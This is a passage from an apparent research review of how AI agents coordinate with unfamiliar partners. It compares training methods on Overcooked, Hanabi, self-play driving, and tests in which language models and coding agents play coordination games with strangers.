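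All these methods assume that the unfamiliar partner will resemble a member of the population or a blend of several members. They can prepare an agent for a slow partner, a beginner or a partner with familiar kinds of habits, but they don't guarantee that it can handle a convention absent from the population.

### Scores in Overcooked V2

The Grounded Coordination Simple kitchen in Overcooked V2 is a longer version of Cat and Dog. Only one cook can see which recipe to make. That cook can press a button, for a small penalty, that shows both cooks the recipe, or signal it another way, perhaps by leaving an ingredient on a counter. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each method.

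| Training method | With its own training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 |
| Self-play from varied positions | 156 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 | 46 |

A pair that stood still would score 0, so self-play agents did worse with strangers than if they had done nothing, because they kept delivering the wrong soup. Other-Play agents scored about the same as a pair that stood still. Varying the starting positions had helped a lot in the original game, but it left most of the gap in place here. This result shows a clash of conventions more clearly than the 2019 study did.

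Fictitious Co-Play did best with strangers, and its gap between the two columns is small, partly because the agent does poorly with everybody. Its score of 46 is less than a third of what self-play agents score with their own partners. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and suggest that a larger one might have helped. Coding agents have passed 120 in the same kitchen with partners from other runs, so higher scores are possible there.

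### When separate runs agree

Most papers on zero-shot coordination rely on inter-seed cross-play. A designer could get a perfect result in that test by giving every run the same random seed, because each run would then produce the same agent and cross-play would be identical to self-play. Entropy regularisation above its threshold also leads every run to the same policy, though it isn't a trick of that kind. The method makes the runs agree, but it has no influence on a stranger who has never heard of it.

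In Hanabi, researchers can test the same agents with partners of very different origins. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built test partners from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player online games played by people. They first trained bots to imitate the players, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for drifting away from human behaviour. They needed the second step because the pure imitators played badly in unfamiliar positions. When paired with copies of themselves, the two-player imitators scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, while the improved bots did so in about 0.1%. The challenge, known as AH2AC2, keeps the bots on a server so nobody can train against them.

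Chirra and colleagues tested existing agents with these bots and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which hobbyists wrote to follow H-group, a published set of human conventions.

| Training method | Other runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot with published convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, ordinary | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO, high entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
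| Off-Belief Learning, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

Choosing among these four methods by inter-seed cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs of the same method (first column), would have meant picking the worst partner for the bots trained on human games (second column). High entropy added almost 9 points in inter-seed cross-play, but the score with the human-trained bots fell by 2 points, which could be chance, since the ordinary IPPO agents varied a great deal. The level 6 agents scored slightly higher than the level 4 agents in inter-seed cross-play and almost 5 points lower with the human-trained bots, though the two also used different learning algorithms.

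None of the four could work with the Will-Hanabi bot, which scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. The people in the recorded games followed H-group conventions too, but Dizdarević and colleagues point out that those players mixed and adapted the conventions, and that the bots trained on their games take account of a partner's unexpected moves. A program with fixed rules is probably less tolerant of such moves. An agent's results with a stranger depend on the stranger's tolerance as well as the agent's own skill, so good results with tolerant partners can hide a lack of skill.

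The best evidence for the usual test is Wolski and colleagues' comparison of Other-Play programs in Yokai. They discarded 11 of their 22 versions for playing badly even with themselves. Among the rest, pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85. This is reassuring for two companies that have agreed to use Other-Play and both have a competent program. It has no bearing on a company that uses another method, and it covers only one game.

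### Whether more diversity is enough

The human-trained Hanabi bots are a hard test of whether training with more kinds of partner helps agents play with unfamiliar ones. Dizdarević and colleagues trained a Fictitious Co-Play agent with 144 partners, four saved copies from each of 36 self-play runs. It averaged 14.01 points with the bots. A level 4 Off-Belief Learning agent, which had no partner population, averaged 21.04 (Chirra and colleagues later got an average of 19.70 across four such agents). An agent trained with just one kind of partner, an imitator built from 1,858 human games, averaged 19.41. Training with one relevant partner therefore worked better than training with 144 irrelevant ones in this comparison, though it included only one Fictitious Co-Play agent.

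Training with varied partners can even make an agent less adaptable. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, for +1 or −1, or bails for 0, and then learns the answer. Bob can score about 12 with any Alice who uses a consistent code by bailing on each new signal and remembering what it meant. But as the population of Alices grew, an agent trained with all of them did not learn to do this well. It drifted towards a fixed strategy that was tolerable with most partners, because that is easier to learn than remembering each partner's code.

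Ni and colleagues sorted the population into groups that work well together, trained a specialist for each group, and had the agent infer during play which group a new partner most resembled. This did better than a single generalist, and its advantage grew as the population did. However, the agent still has to treat each new partner as a member of one of the existing groups.

Another weakness of the usual training objective is that it averages over partners. Suppose that 80 of 100 Bobs read the light as "on for cat", and 20 read it the other way. If Alice can't tell them apart, 80% is just enough to make the light better on average than the wall, so she learns to use the light. She then loses 10 with one stranger in five. Training with twice as many Bobs in the same proportions would give the same result.

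Average test scores can hide large differences between games. With the human-trained bots, Other-Play agents had a mean score of 13.91 but a median of 19, so they scored 19 or more in at least half of their games and averaged no more than about 9 in the rest.

Training for the worst partner instead of the average one would make Alice remove the wall. But if the population includes even one Bob who names the wrong animal while looking straight at it, she can lose 15 even after removing the wall, and her only safe choice is to bail every time. Someone therefore has to decide which bad partners to prepare for. GOAT searches only among partners that its generative model can produce. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) instead makes the agent itself more cautious. In a reduced Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, its agents lost less performance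 than ordinary ones when paired with unfamiliar partners.

Defenders of partner populations reply that the early ones were badly chosen and that better ones will close the gap, and some evidence supports them. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* compares several methods with 12 unfamiliar partners who have different preferences, in layouts where each player sees only what is nearby. In an open layout, GAMMA and GOAT scored 163 and 166, ahead of Fictitious Co-Play at 142 and Maximum Entropy Population at 116. In a ring-shaped layout, GOAT's deliberately difficult partners helped it score 77, against about 50 for the other three. In a third layout, all four scored about 20. The paper's own method improves the partner generator and teaches the agent to infer where a partner it cannot see is and what that partner will do next. It scored 249 in the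 open layout and 126 in the ring, so the other methods clearly left room for improvement.

These results support a modest version of the reply, that well-chosen training partners help, and help more when the agent learns to tell partners apart. They give less support to the claim that such training closes the gap, because the measured gap depends on which partners are in the test. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for example, the agent trains with 16 partners and is tested with a separate set, but the same procedure generated both. This is a fair test of whether the agent has memorised its training partners, but a much weaker test of whether the procedure has left out a kind of partner that exists.

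Imitations of people have a similar limit. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how imitation models and the people they imitated divided the cooking and deliveries in Overcooked. The models covered only part of the human range. The Hanabi bots have a more obvious gap because everyone in their training data followed H-group conventions. A good score with them is no evidence of a good score with a person who has never read those conventions.

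Tests with real people avoid this problem but create another, because people adapt to the agent. A person who learns to step around an agent that doesn't give way raises its score, but this takes attention that may be scarce in an emergency. Questionnaires can help show who is adapting. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with six agents in two of the standard Overcooked kitchens, and asked how adaptable and how frustrating each agent was. Three of the agents were trained with Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population and CoMeDi in those same two kitchens. The agent that scored highest, and that people rated the most adaptable, had trained with a varied population across many other kitchens but never in these two.

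## Testing in unfamiliar situations

An agent trained in only one Overcooked kitchen is usually useless in any other. Jha and colleagues tested agents trained with two methods that do fairly well with new partners: Fictitious Co-Play, and E3T, which mixes random moves into the training partner's play and teaches the agent to predict its partner's next move. In 100 new kitchens, these agents did not deliver a single soup. Jha and colleagues think the agents had learned sequences such as "go to the third square from the left and interact", which stop working when the onions are somewhere else.

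### Many kitchens, one partner

Cross-Environment Cooperation, the method Jha and colleagues propose, varies the kitchen instead of the partner. The agent only ever plays with a copy of itself, but a program generates a new kitchen for each episode:

1. The program picks one of the five standard kitchens at random and removes everything except the walls.
2. It puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter where the cooks can reach them, then adds a second of each wherever there is room.
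3. It places the two cooks at random. If a wall divides the kitchen, each cook gets one side.
4. It rotates about half of the kitchens by 90 degrees, and starts again if the objects are in the same positions as in a test kitchen.

The idea is that a private habit stops being useful when the surroundings keep changing. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, one ordinary self-play agent always walked clockwise and relied on the cook at the top to do most of the work. Another walked counterclockwise and relied on the cook at the bottom. These two agents struggled to work together. An agent trained across different kitchens had no fixed route and spent most of its time near the pots, the ingredients and the serving counter. It could work with either of them.

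The main test used the five standard kitchens, which the program never generated in training. With partners from other training runs, Cross-Environment Cooperation averaged 130.5 points there, or between six and seven soups. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored lower, even though their agents had trained in those kitchens. Cross-Environment Cooperation also did best in the 100 new kitchens. In a version of the green-squares game where agents could see only the squares next to them, it scored 0.74 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.61 for a method that used a population of partners and 0.03 for self-play.

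Jha and colleagues gave copies of their trained agents another 100 million steps of training, about 3% of the original amount, in a single standard kitchen. The copies got better at working with new partners in that kitchen, but their average score in the 100 new kitchens fell to 42 points. A general agent that keeps learning after it is deployed in one place could lose its general skill in the same way, even as it gets better at routine work.

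Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, 40 for each of the two hardest standard kitchens. With these partners, Cross-Environment Cooperation scored higher than self-play and Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had the advantage of training in the test kitchen. People still found it more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable to play with than E3T, and they bumped into it less. Jha and colleagues suggest that it loses points by getting out of the way and going along with a person's poor plan. Going along with the partner could be a drawback in an emergency, when the partner's plan may well be poor.

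### Habits that fit every kitchen

Researchers disagree about whether varied surroundings are enough to prevent private conventions. Jha and colleagues conclude that varying the surroundings during training can prepare agents for new partners better than varying the partners does. Their training runs might have looked compatible only because all of them had settled on the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. To test for this, Jha and colleagues paired their agents with agents from other methods, and the results were about as good as those of population methods.

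Zhang and colleagues disagree, and their foraging game shows why some conventions should survive. Two agents earn a reward only while both stand on the same one of two goals, and the goals move from one episode to the next. "Both go to the upper goal" and "both go to the lower goal" each work wherever the goals are. Training on more layouts therefore gives no reason to prefer either rule, just as more calls from Ann would not have settled whether the caller or Ann should ring back. Two agents that learned different rules could stand on different goals for the whole episode.

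In the experiment, self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents failed when the goals were in new places. Agents trained with Cross-Environment Cooperation performed well with the new goal locations but earned less reward when they were paired with a new partner.

Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of habit in Overcooked. In the ring-shaped kitchen, some agents trained across many kitchens set off clockwise and others counterclockwise. The rule "always walk clockwise" works however the program rotates the ring. They also measured how differently eight agents behaved in the same positions, where 0 means they all choose alike. Across the five standard kitchens, the average was 0.299 for agents trained in many kitchens and 0.309 for the self-play agents that Fictitious Co-Play uses as partners. Training in varied kitchens evidently did not make the agents alike, though the score measures variety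 rather than failure, since different choices don't always clash.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, from a third group, gives figures for the failures. It compares ordinary self-play with Cross-Environment Cooperation, using ten runs of each.

| Kitchen | Self-play: own partner | Self-play: other runs | Cross-Environment Cooperation: own partner | Cross-Environment Cooperation: other runs |
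|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 82 | 52 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 203 | 175 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 221 | 219 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 112 | 81 |

In the Coordination Ring kitchen, training in varied kitchens cut the loss with a new partner from 246 points to 28. But in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, the agents still lost more than a quarter of their score. Training across kitchens removes habits that depend on a particular kitchen, which seem to account for most of the loss in these kitchens, but it leaves habits that work in any kitchen as long as the partner shares them.

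### Varying the partners as well

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, trains a new agent with partners that have these leftover habits. In the first stage, several agents train separately, each with copies of itself in many generated environments. As in Fictitious Co-Play, the designer also keeps early and midway versions of each agent. In the second stage, the new agent trains with all these partners, which no longer learn, again in many environments.

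The new agent must also predict the game's next state from what it has seen so far and the action it has chosen. If its partner is about to drop an onion in a pot, the next state will include the onion in that pot, so an accurate prediction requires a good guess about what the partner will do.

The prediction task seems to matter. Jha and colleagues had already tried combining varied kitchens with E3T's noisy partners, and the average score in the standard kitchens dropped from 130.5 to 28. They suspected the agents needed larger networks and longer training. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task from their own method, scores with new partners clearly fell.

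In the foraging game, Co-Play was the only method that did well in all four combinations of familiar and new partners and goals. Cross-Environment Cooperation did well with new goals and a familiar partner, but when the partner was also new, it earned about half as much as Co-Play. Testing it only with a familiar partner would not have revealed this gap.

Co-Play also beat Cross-Environment Cooperation in 100 new Overcooked kitchens, where methods trained in a single kitchen failed again. The unfamiliar partners in the simulated tests came from other runs of the same kind of training, so the study with 73 people is better evidence. Co-Play scored highest of the agents in that study.

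Part of the explanation may be that the agent learns to judge its partner's skill. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal activity whether the partner came from early, middle or late training, and its accuracy rose as the episode went on. The same analysis found no comparable signal in a Cross-Environment Cooperation agent. The first agent also adjusted its behaviour to its partner's skill. In one position, the nearer pot held one onion and the farther pot held two. With a skilled partner, the agent dropped its onion in the nearer pot and left the partner to bring the last one. With a weak partner, it tended to walk to the farther pot and finish that soup itself. This skill would be useful with a relief colleague whom nobody has had time to assess.

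### Variety without new kitchens

A designer who cannot generate new environments can make partners behave as if the environment had changed. State-Blocked Coordination, the method from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, does this by penalising a training partner for entering a chosen state. In the simplest version, the partner's reward is

R′ = R − α if the next state is blocked, and R otherwise,

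where α is the size of the penalty. In practice the penalty grows as the partner gets closer to the blocked state. A partner that has to avoid one corner of a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, will find another way to deliver soup. The main agent trains partly with such partners and partly with copies of itself, and nobody tells it what the partners are avoiding. Blocking the only route to the plates would just produce a useless partner, so the method gradually stops choosing states whose loss ruins the task.

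The clearest results come from a game in which four agents must cover four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners but only 77 with agents from other runs, while State-Blocked Coordination scored 982 with its own partners and 957 with agents from other runs. In Overcooked, State-Blocked Coordination scored 168 in Counter Circuit and 316 in Coordination Ring when paired with agents from other runs. Both scores were well above those of Cross-Environment Cooperation, which used one hundred times as many training steps. Without the penalised partners, the Counter Circuit score dropped to 38. State-Blocked Coordination also did best in all five standard kitchens in a study with 40 people.

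These agents trained in the same kitchens where they were later tested, with settings tuned for each kitchen, so the results are evidence about working with new partners. The agents had practised with partners who avoid the corner, but had never had to find their own way around a real obstruction. In the hospital example, they would be ready for borrowed robots but not necessarily for closed fire doors.

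### How unfamiliar the test kitchens were

The success of Cross-Environment Cooperation depends on how different the test kitchens were from the training ones. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, have a good case when they object that the method trains on variations of the kitchens used to test it. The generator starts from the walls of those five kitchens and excludes only the exact arrangement of objects, so an agent that enters Counter Circuit for the first time has already worked inside the same walls millions of times.

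The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge tests agents in kitchens they have not trained in. The agents train in kitchens with 1 to 15 walls, which a program places at random or learns to place. They are then tested in the five standard kitchens. The best of four training methods, in which a second network learns to design useful kitchens, averaged 13 points in the test. That is less than one soup per episode, even though the agents were working with copies of themselves. Agents trained in kitchens laid out entirely at random averaged 4 points, while an agent trained directly in the five standard kitchens averaged 217.

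Ruhdorfer and colleagues built another 32 test kitchens, most of them by mirroring, rotating or squeezing a simple square one, which shouldn't require a different strategy. Their best method averaged 31 points in medium-sized versions and 5 in squeezed ones. They also retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them in these 32 kitchens, where the agents averaged 0.46.

That near-zero score is damaging, but Ruhdorfer and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and a technical mismatch between the two set-ups could also explain it. Jha and colleagues object that the benchmark's training kitchens can be impossible to complete, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that about a quarter of the randomly generated ones were. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained their agents for about 400 million steps, compared with 3 billion for Cross-Environment Cooperation. The low scores may therefore partly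 reflect wasted or insufficient training, and they don't establish that varied training cannot prepare an agent for new wall layouts.

Testing agents with unfamiliar partners in a new situation adds little if they already fail there with familiar ones. The best agents in the benchmark often scored only slightly more with unfamiliar partners than an agent that moved at random, but they also failed in several of these kitchens with copies of themselves. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) reports better results on the benchmark. Its method keeps choosing partners close to the limit of what the agent can currently learn from, and it can choose kitchens along with partners.

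### Self-play on the road

The strongest evidence that self-play can prepare agents for new surroundings comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without any examples of human driving. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in a simulator called Gigaflow. Each simulated world contains up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one network.

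These copies are less alike than the two cooks in a self-play kitchen. The simulator gives each road user its own size and priorities, such as how much weight it gives to avoiding collisions or obeying red lights. Road users can't see one another's priorities, so the policy has to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic. The simulator also varies the maps by stretching, skewing and mirroring the eight originals.

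Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also kept ordinary driving from dominating the training. Their method discards up to 80% of the experience, mainly moments when things went about as well as the network had predicted. Rare failures hardly affect an average score, and discarding routine experience helps with this problem, but only for events that happen at least occasionally in training.

Without further training, the same policy beat the best specialised systems on three outside benchmarks. One of them, nuPlan, uses real maps, including some of places where people drive on the left. The policy had 15 collisions in its 1,118 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute all 15 to faults in the benchmark or to other road users. On Waymax, which uses recorded traffic from several American cities, they counted 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios and judged that the policy caused five that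 it could have avoided. Even if they judged their own system generously, this is a very low failure rate on roads that were not in its training.

They also tested two road closures. In one, a blockage forced several highway lanes into one. In the other, three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights. Every vehicle reliably got through the first after about 90 million km of training, but the second required the full 1.6 billion km. An earlier version of the policy that drove well in ordinary traffic could still have failed at the second closure.

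All the vehicles in both closures ran on the same policy, so they faced an unusual situation with familiar partners. The vehicles also shared a policy in the test that produced the paper's most striking figure, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents. For that test, the simulator reduced the random disturbances and made every driver put safety first.

The benchmarks include other kinds of partner, but these are mostly simple programs. In Waymax, a standard formula moves cars along the paths that human drivers took. Real drivers would respond to the policy in more ways, such as waving it through or refusing to let it in. The third benchmark, CARLA, is also less of a test of new roads, because Gigaflow's training maps were altered versions of CARLA's. All of these tests took place in simulation, which left out most of the problem of seeing the road.

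A later attempt to build a similar system shows what can go wrong with unfamiliar drivers. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. Their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on CARLA routes, while Gigaflow scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth the size and were trained on much less experience, so the low scores are only weak evidence against Gigaflow itself.

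Sisask and colleagues also tested the policy in 63 scenarios where two copies approached an intersection or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a give-way line. They never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, the opposite of what the traffic code requires. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one scenario. The copies' way of deciding who went first worked between them but had almost nothing to do with the rule that human drivers follow. Training had never penalised crossing the line, so nothing in it favoured the human rule.

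In some CARLA tests with other drivers, the policy pulled out to pass a car and met an oncoming vehicle, and both braked and stayed where they were. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relied too heavily on other drivers cooperating. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the same general concern, that drivers trained only in self-play may behave in ways that people can't safely coordinate with. Its proposed solution is to reward behavior that is likely according to a model of human driving.

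Another way to handle new roads is to train for them in advance. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving policy to a city by running self-play on that city's map. This is sensible for a planned launch, but in a sudden disaster there may be no map available beforehand and no time to train.

### What counts as a new situation

The environments in the papers by Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues differ only in how an episode starts, so a new kitchen is formally a new starting position in the same game. It is still a demanding test, as the agents that delivered no soup show, but everything the agent has learned about what its actions do remains true.

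| Test | What is new | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-Environment Cooperation and Co-Play in Overcooked | Arrangement of objects, partner | Wall plans, recipe, rules, rewards |
| Overcooked Generalisation Challenge | Walls, arrangement of objects, and in some tests the partner | Recipe, rules, rewards |
| State-Blocked Coordination | Partner | Kitchen, rules, rewards |
| Gigaflow on nuPlan and Waymax | Roads, programs driving the other cars, errors in the recorded data | The basic task of driving to a goal without collisions |

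People can't reliably judge how new a change is to an agent by how dramatic it looks. Sisask and colleagues switched off all traffic lights in half of their training episodes, so a power cut that darkened every signal in Tartu would be ordinary for their policy. The policy had serious trouble with a less dramatic change, which was that CARLA's cars respond to steering and acceleration differently from those in the training simulator. Early versions steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. The problem eased only after they varied the strength of the controls in training.

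The tests do cover some features of a crisis. An agent may have to work with a stranger in a place it has never seen, and the driving tests add blocked roads, missing traffic-light data and obstacles that appear at the last moment. If the hospital's robots always knew which fire doors were closed, an evacuation with borrowed robots would be roughly this kind of problem, and training in many corridors with many partners would be a reasonable way to prepare.

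The standard Overcooked tests omit many kinds of unforeseen change. The whole kitchen is visible from the first step and stays the same until the end, so no pot breaks halfway through and the serving counter never stops accepting soup. Such a failure would be especially difficult for an agent that relies on predicting the next state, because its predictions would be wrong about the kitchen as well as the partner. The tests also keep the rewards and the time limit fixed, do not cut off any communication the agents depend on, and rarely give an agent more to keep track of than in training.

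To find out about these features, the hospital would have to include them in a drill. It could close a door after two robots had entered the corridor, leave the closure off their maps, and use a borrowed robot as one of the two.

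## Testing language-model agents

The agents described so far started training with no knowledge of the world. They could learn what a fire door is only if their simulator contained one. A language model is first trained on a huge amount of text, including descriptions of kitchens, evacuations, traffic rules and people who misunderstand each other. It can also follow the rules of an unfamiliar task without further training. If broad experience produces a general skill at working with strangers, language models are good candidates to have it.

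A good score could still have several explanations. Two models might coordinate because both can work out what a stranger is likely to do. They might also coordinate because they learned from much the same text, which could make the same option stand out to both or could have contained the solution to the test. Two copies of one model may coordinate because they share habits. Relying on shared text or habits could be useless or even harmful with a partner from a different background.

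### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on nine games, each of which isolates one difficulty. Besides Cat and Dog and its ten-round version, the games include Narrow Tunnel and Brittle Bridge. In Narrow Tunnel, two players start at opposite ends of a tunnel, and one has to let the other through. The game imitates a real incident in which two Waymo cars each tried to yield to the other at a narrow passage. In Brittle Bridge, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn.

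Some models chose each move from a written description of the position. Others wrote a program for both roles in a single attempt, without testing it. All received an explanation of cross-play and instructions to aim for a high score in it, so they had no reason to assume their partner would be a copy of themselves.

Cat and Dog produced some of the clearest failures. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning of the light was better and that removing the wall was safe, but it chose "on for cat" to avoid the penalty for removing it. GPT-5.2 treated a lit bulb as a warning and concluded that "on for dog" was the natural convention. It did not consider bailing, and the pair lost 10.

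The programs had the same weakness. They averaged 9.75 points when paired with themselves, 2.41 with programs from other runs of the same model, and −0.51 with programs from other models. Always removing the wall would have earned 5 with any of these partners. Among the models that chose their own moves, Grok 4.1 Fast did badly even with a copy of itself, because it turned the light on whichever animal it saw. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose sensibly, removing the wall as Alice and bailing as Bob when the light was their only information.

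More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. When GPT-5 mini reasoned for longer, its average fell from 3.23 to 0.86 because it more often assumed a shared convention that did not exist. With Claude Opus 5, Alice removed the wall in 0% of games at low effort and 74% at high effort. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, she removed it in only 11% of games, compared with about 75% with the older GPT-5.2. Operators therefore can't assume that a more capable successor will be at least as careful with strangers as the model it replaces.

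### What models find obvious

Language models can use the names of things to coordinate, which game-trained agents usually can't. This helped them in a symmetrical version of the game Tiny Hanabi, where the first player sees a card numbered 1 or 2 and picks A, B or C. Choosing B guarantees 8 points if the partner responds sensibly. To earn 10 every time, the pair needs a code, either A for 1 and C for 2 or the reverse. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them used A for 1 and C for 2. Methods such as Other-Play, which ignore labels, would have scored 8.

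In the original version of Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse code earns 10 in every deal. Some models found that code and others kept to alphabetical order, so the average score when different models played together fell to 6.48.

Which choice seems obvious also depends on the wording. Some programs for the Cat and Dog game paired "cat" with "on" because each came first in its list. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and paired "cat" with "off". In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) alphabetically. When Hayler and colleagues translated the game into German, or replaced "on" and "off" with red and blue lights, several models played differently although the payoffs were the same.

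The models were also told that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a consistent idea of the natural convention could have used it here to earn 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 almost stopped removing the wall and turned the light on for both animals, so the light gave Bob no information. These models therefore lacked a general skill at the game, and most of them also lacked a dependable shared habit.

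### Written principles

If models don't recognise an arbitrary convention on their own, developers could agree to give them all the same advice. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short principle for this purpose. Under it, a model should avoid any action that relies on a signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed, or on roles that could be swapped in the same way.

Hayler and colleagues tested the advice in Cat and Dog by pairing models from four companies in all 16 combinations and playing five games with each pairing. Models given the principle succeeded in every game, scoring 5, while the average across the pairings without it was 3.3. Worked examples of good coordination from three other games raised the average to 4.3, although with so few games the increase could be chance. One of those examples showed the safe choice in symmetrical Tiny Hanabi, whose payoffs closely resemble those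 of Cat and Dog. Several models evidently failed to apply the lesson from Tiny Hanabi to Cat and Dog until they were given it as a general principle.

The principle lowers scores in games that reward a convention formed during play. In the ten-round game without it, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With the principle, both took the fallback in every round and scored 50. This prevented occasional disasters for GPT-5.2, which had scored below 50 in 16% of its games. Whether that justifies GPT-5.2's average loss of 33 points a game depends on how much worse a disaster is than a mediocre result.

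In Brittle Bridge, even the safety benefit was doubtful. Without the principle, Grok's pairs sometimes brought the bridge down, which carried a 1,000-point penalty. With it, the bridge stayed up, but the share of failed crossings rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other to go first. Similar waiting between rescue robots at a doorway could prevent a collision but delay help to the people inside.

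Hayler and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to search for a better principle. It proposed wordings, and the search kept those that gave Grok's programs the best cross-play scores in just two games, Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The winning version advises a model to prefer actions that would make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It was about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one. It also worked better when Grok chose its moves directly, and it brought modest gains when different companies' models played together.

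This is some evidence that a lesson learned on a few games can carry over to others, although the lesson was a piece of advice and the model did not change. But the new principle did not improve play between separate runs of the other models, and neither version of the principle raised the scores of models that chose their own moves in a small version of Hanabi.

### Programs written in advance

Chirra and colleagues reached a much more favourable result with coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running programs. The agent received the rules of a game and instructions to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. It could run trial games, but only between copies of its own program. It had up to two hours to revise the program, and it recorded the reason for each change. The finished program then played without the language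 model.

Each model produced six programs for every game, in separate sessions with differently worded instructions. No session had access to the others' programs, so an agent had to guess which of its ideas would work with a program it had not seen. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote imitation partners to test its drafts.

The programs worked far better with unfamiliar partners than any earlier method in all six kitchens of Overcooked V2. In the demonstration kitchens, a cook who knows the recipe can start the dish and let the other cook copy it. The grounded kitchens have a button that displays the recipe. In the test-time kitchens, the cooks must agree on a signal during the game.

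| Kitchen | Best game-trained method, other runs | GPT-6 Astra, own program | GPT-6 Astra, other runs | Claude Fable 5.1, own program | Claude Fable 5.1, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 198 | 191 | 200 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 62 | 213 | 211 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 138 | 137 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 152 | 150 | 158 | 130 |
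| Test-time, simple | 7 | 161 | 155 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 214 | 177 | 231 | 218 |

In Yokai, a card game in which players must infer what a partner knows from the cards the partner moves, the two models' programs scored 7.3 and 7.0 when paired with programs from other runs. The best game-trained method had scored 4.8. In a harder version with imperfect memory, game-trained agents scored almost nothing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.5 and 6.9, compared with 5.7 for human pairs in a small sample of 25 games.

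Programs written by different companies' models also worked together, and in both games they scored higher than the best that game-trained agents had achieved with partners from other runs of their own method. The best cross-company pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Less capable models did much worse. In the simple test-time kitchen, programs written by the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 8 with one another. A fleet that mixes strong and weak models could therefore be less dependable than one would expect from the cross-company scores.

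Chirra and colleagues also asked the agents to maximise self-play scores instead. The more capable models then wrote programs with higher self-play scores, but those scores dropped more when the programs were paired with strangers. A strong model can use the same ability to write a robust program or a highly specialised one, depending on its instructions. A company that asks its coding agent to make its own robots work together as fast as possible is therefore encouraging it to use private conventions.

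### When both partners adapt

The test-time kitchens come closest to testing the skill that the written principles suppressed, building a convention with a stranger. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs, the cook who knows the recipe places a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the partner adds to the pot. The cook reuses signals that worked and tries another if the partner does nothing. If the marker changes after cooking has begun, the other cook's part of the program treats the change as a correction and can put the unwanted dish aside.

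One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs keeps a list of 17 explanations for what a partner's position and direction might mean, including that they mean nothing. It adjusts its confidence in each as dishes are delivered. Another program switches signals if the pot stays empty for 20 steps.

These programs respond to information about their actual partner, which is good evidence of a general skill within the game. But the language model chose the 17 explanations and the 20-step limit before play began. The program could not revise them if a partner's signals meant something outside the list, or if smoke slowed the partner so much that it needed 25 steps.

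In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) show why a partner who adapts in return is harder to coordinate with than one who doesn't. They trained agents to cook one of three recipes with a partner who also had to pick one. Agents trained with existing methods succeeded about 95% of the time with partners who kept to a recipe, but between 35% and 56% of the time with partners who watched first and then adapted. Each side often waited for the other to commit, much like the two Waymo cars at the narrow passage.

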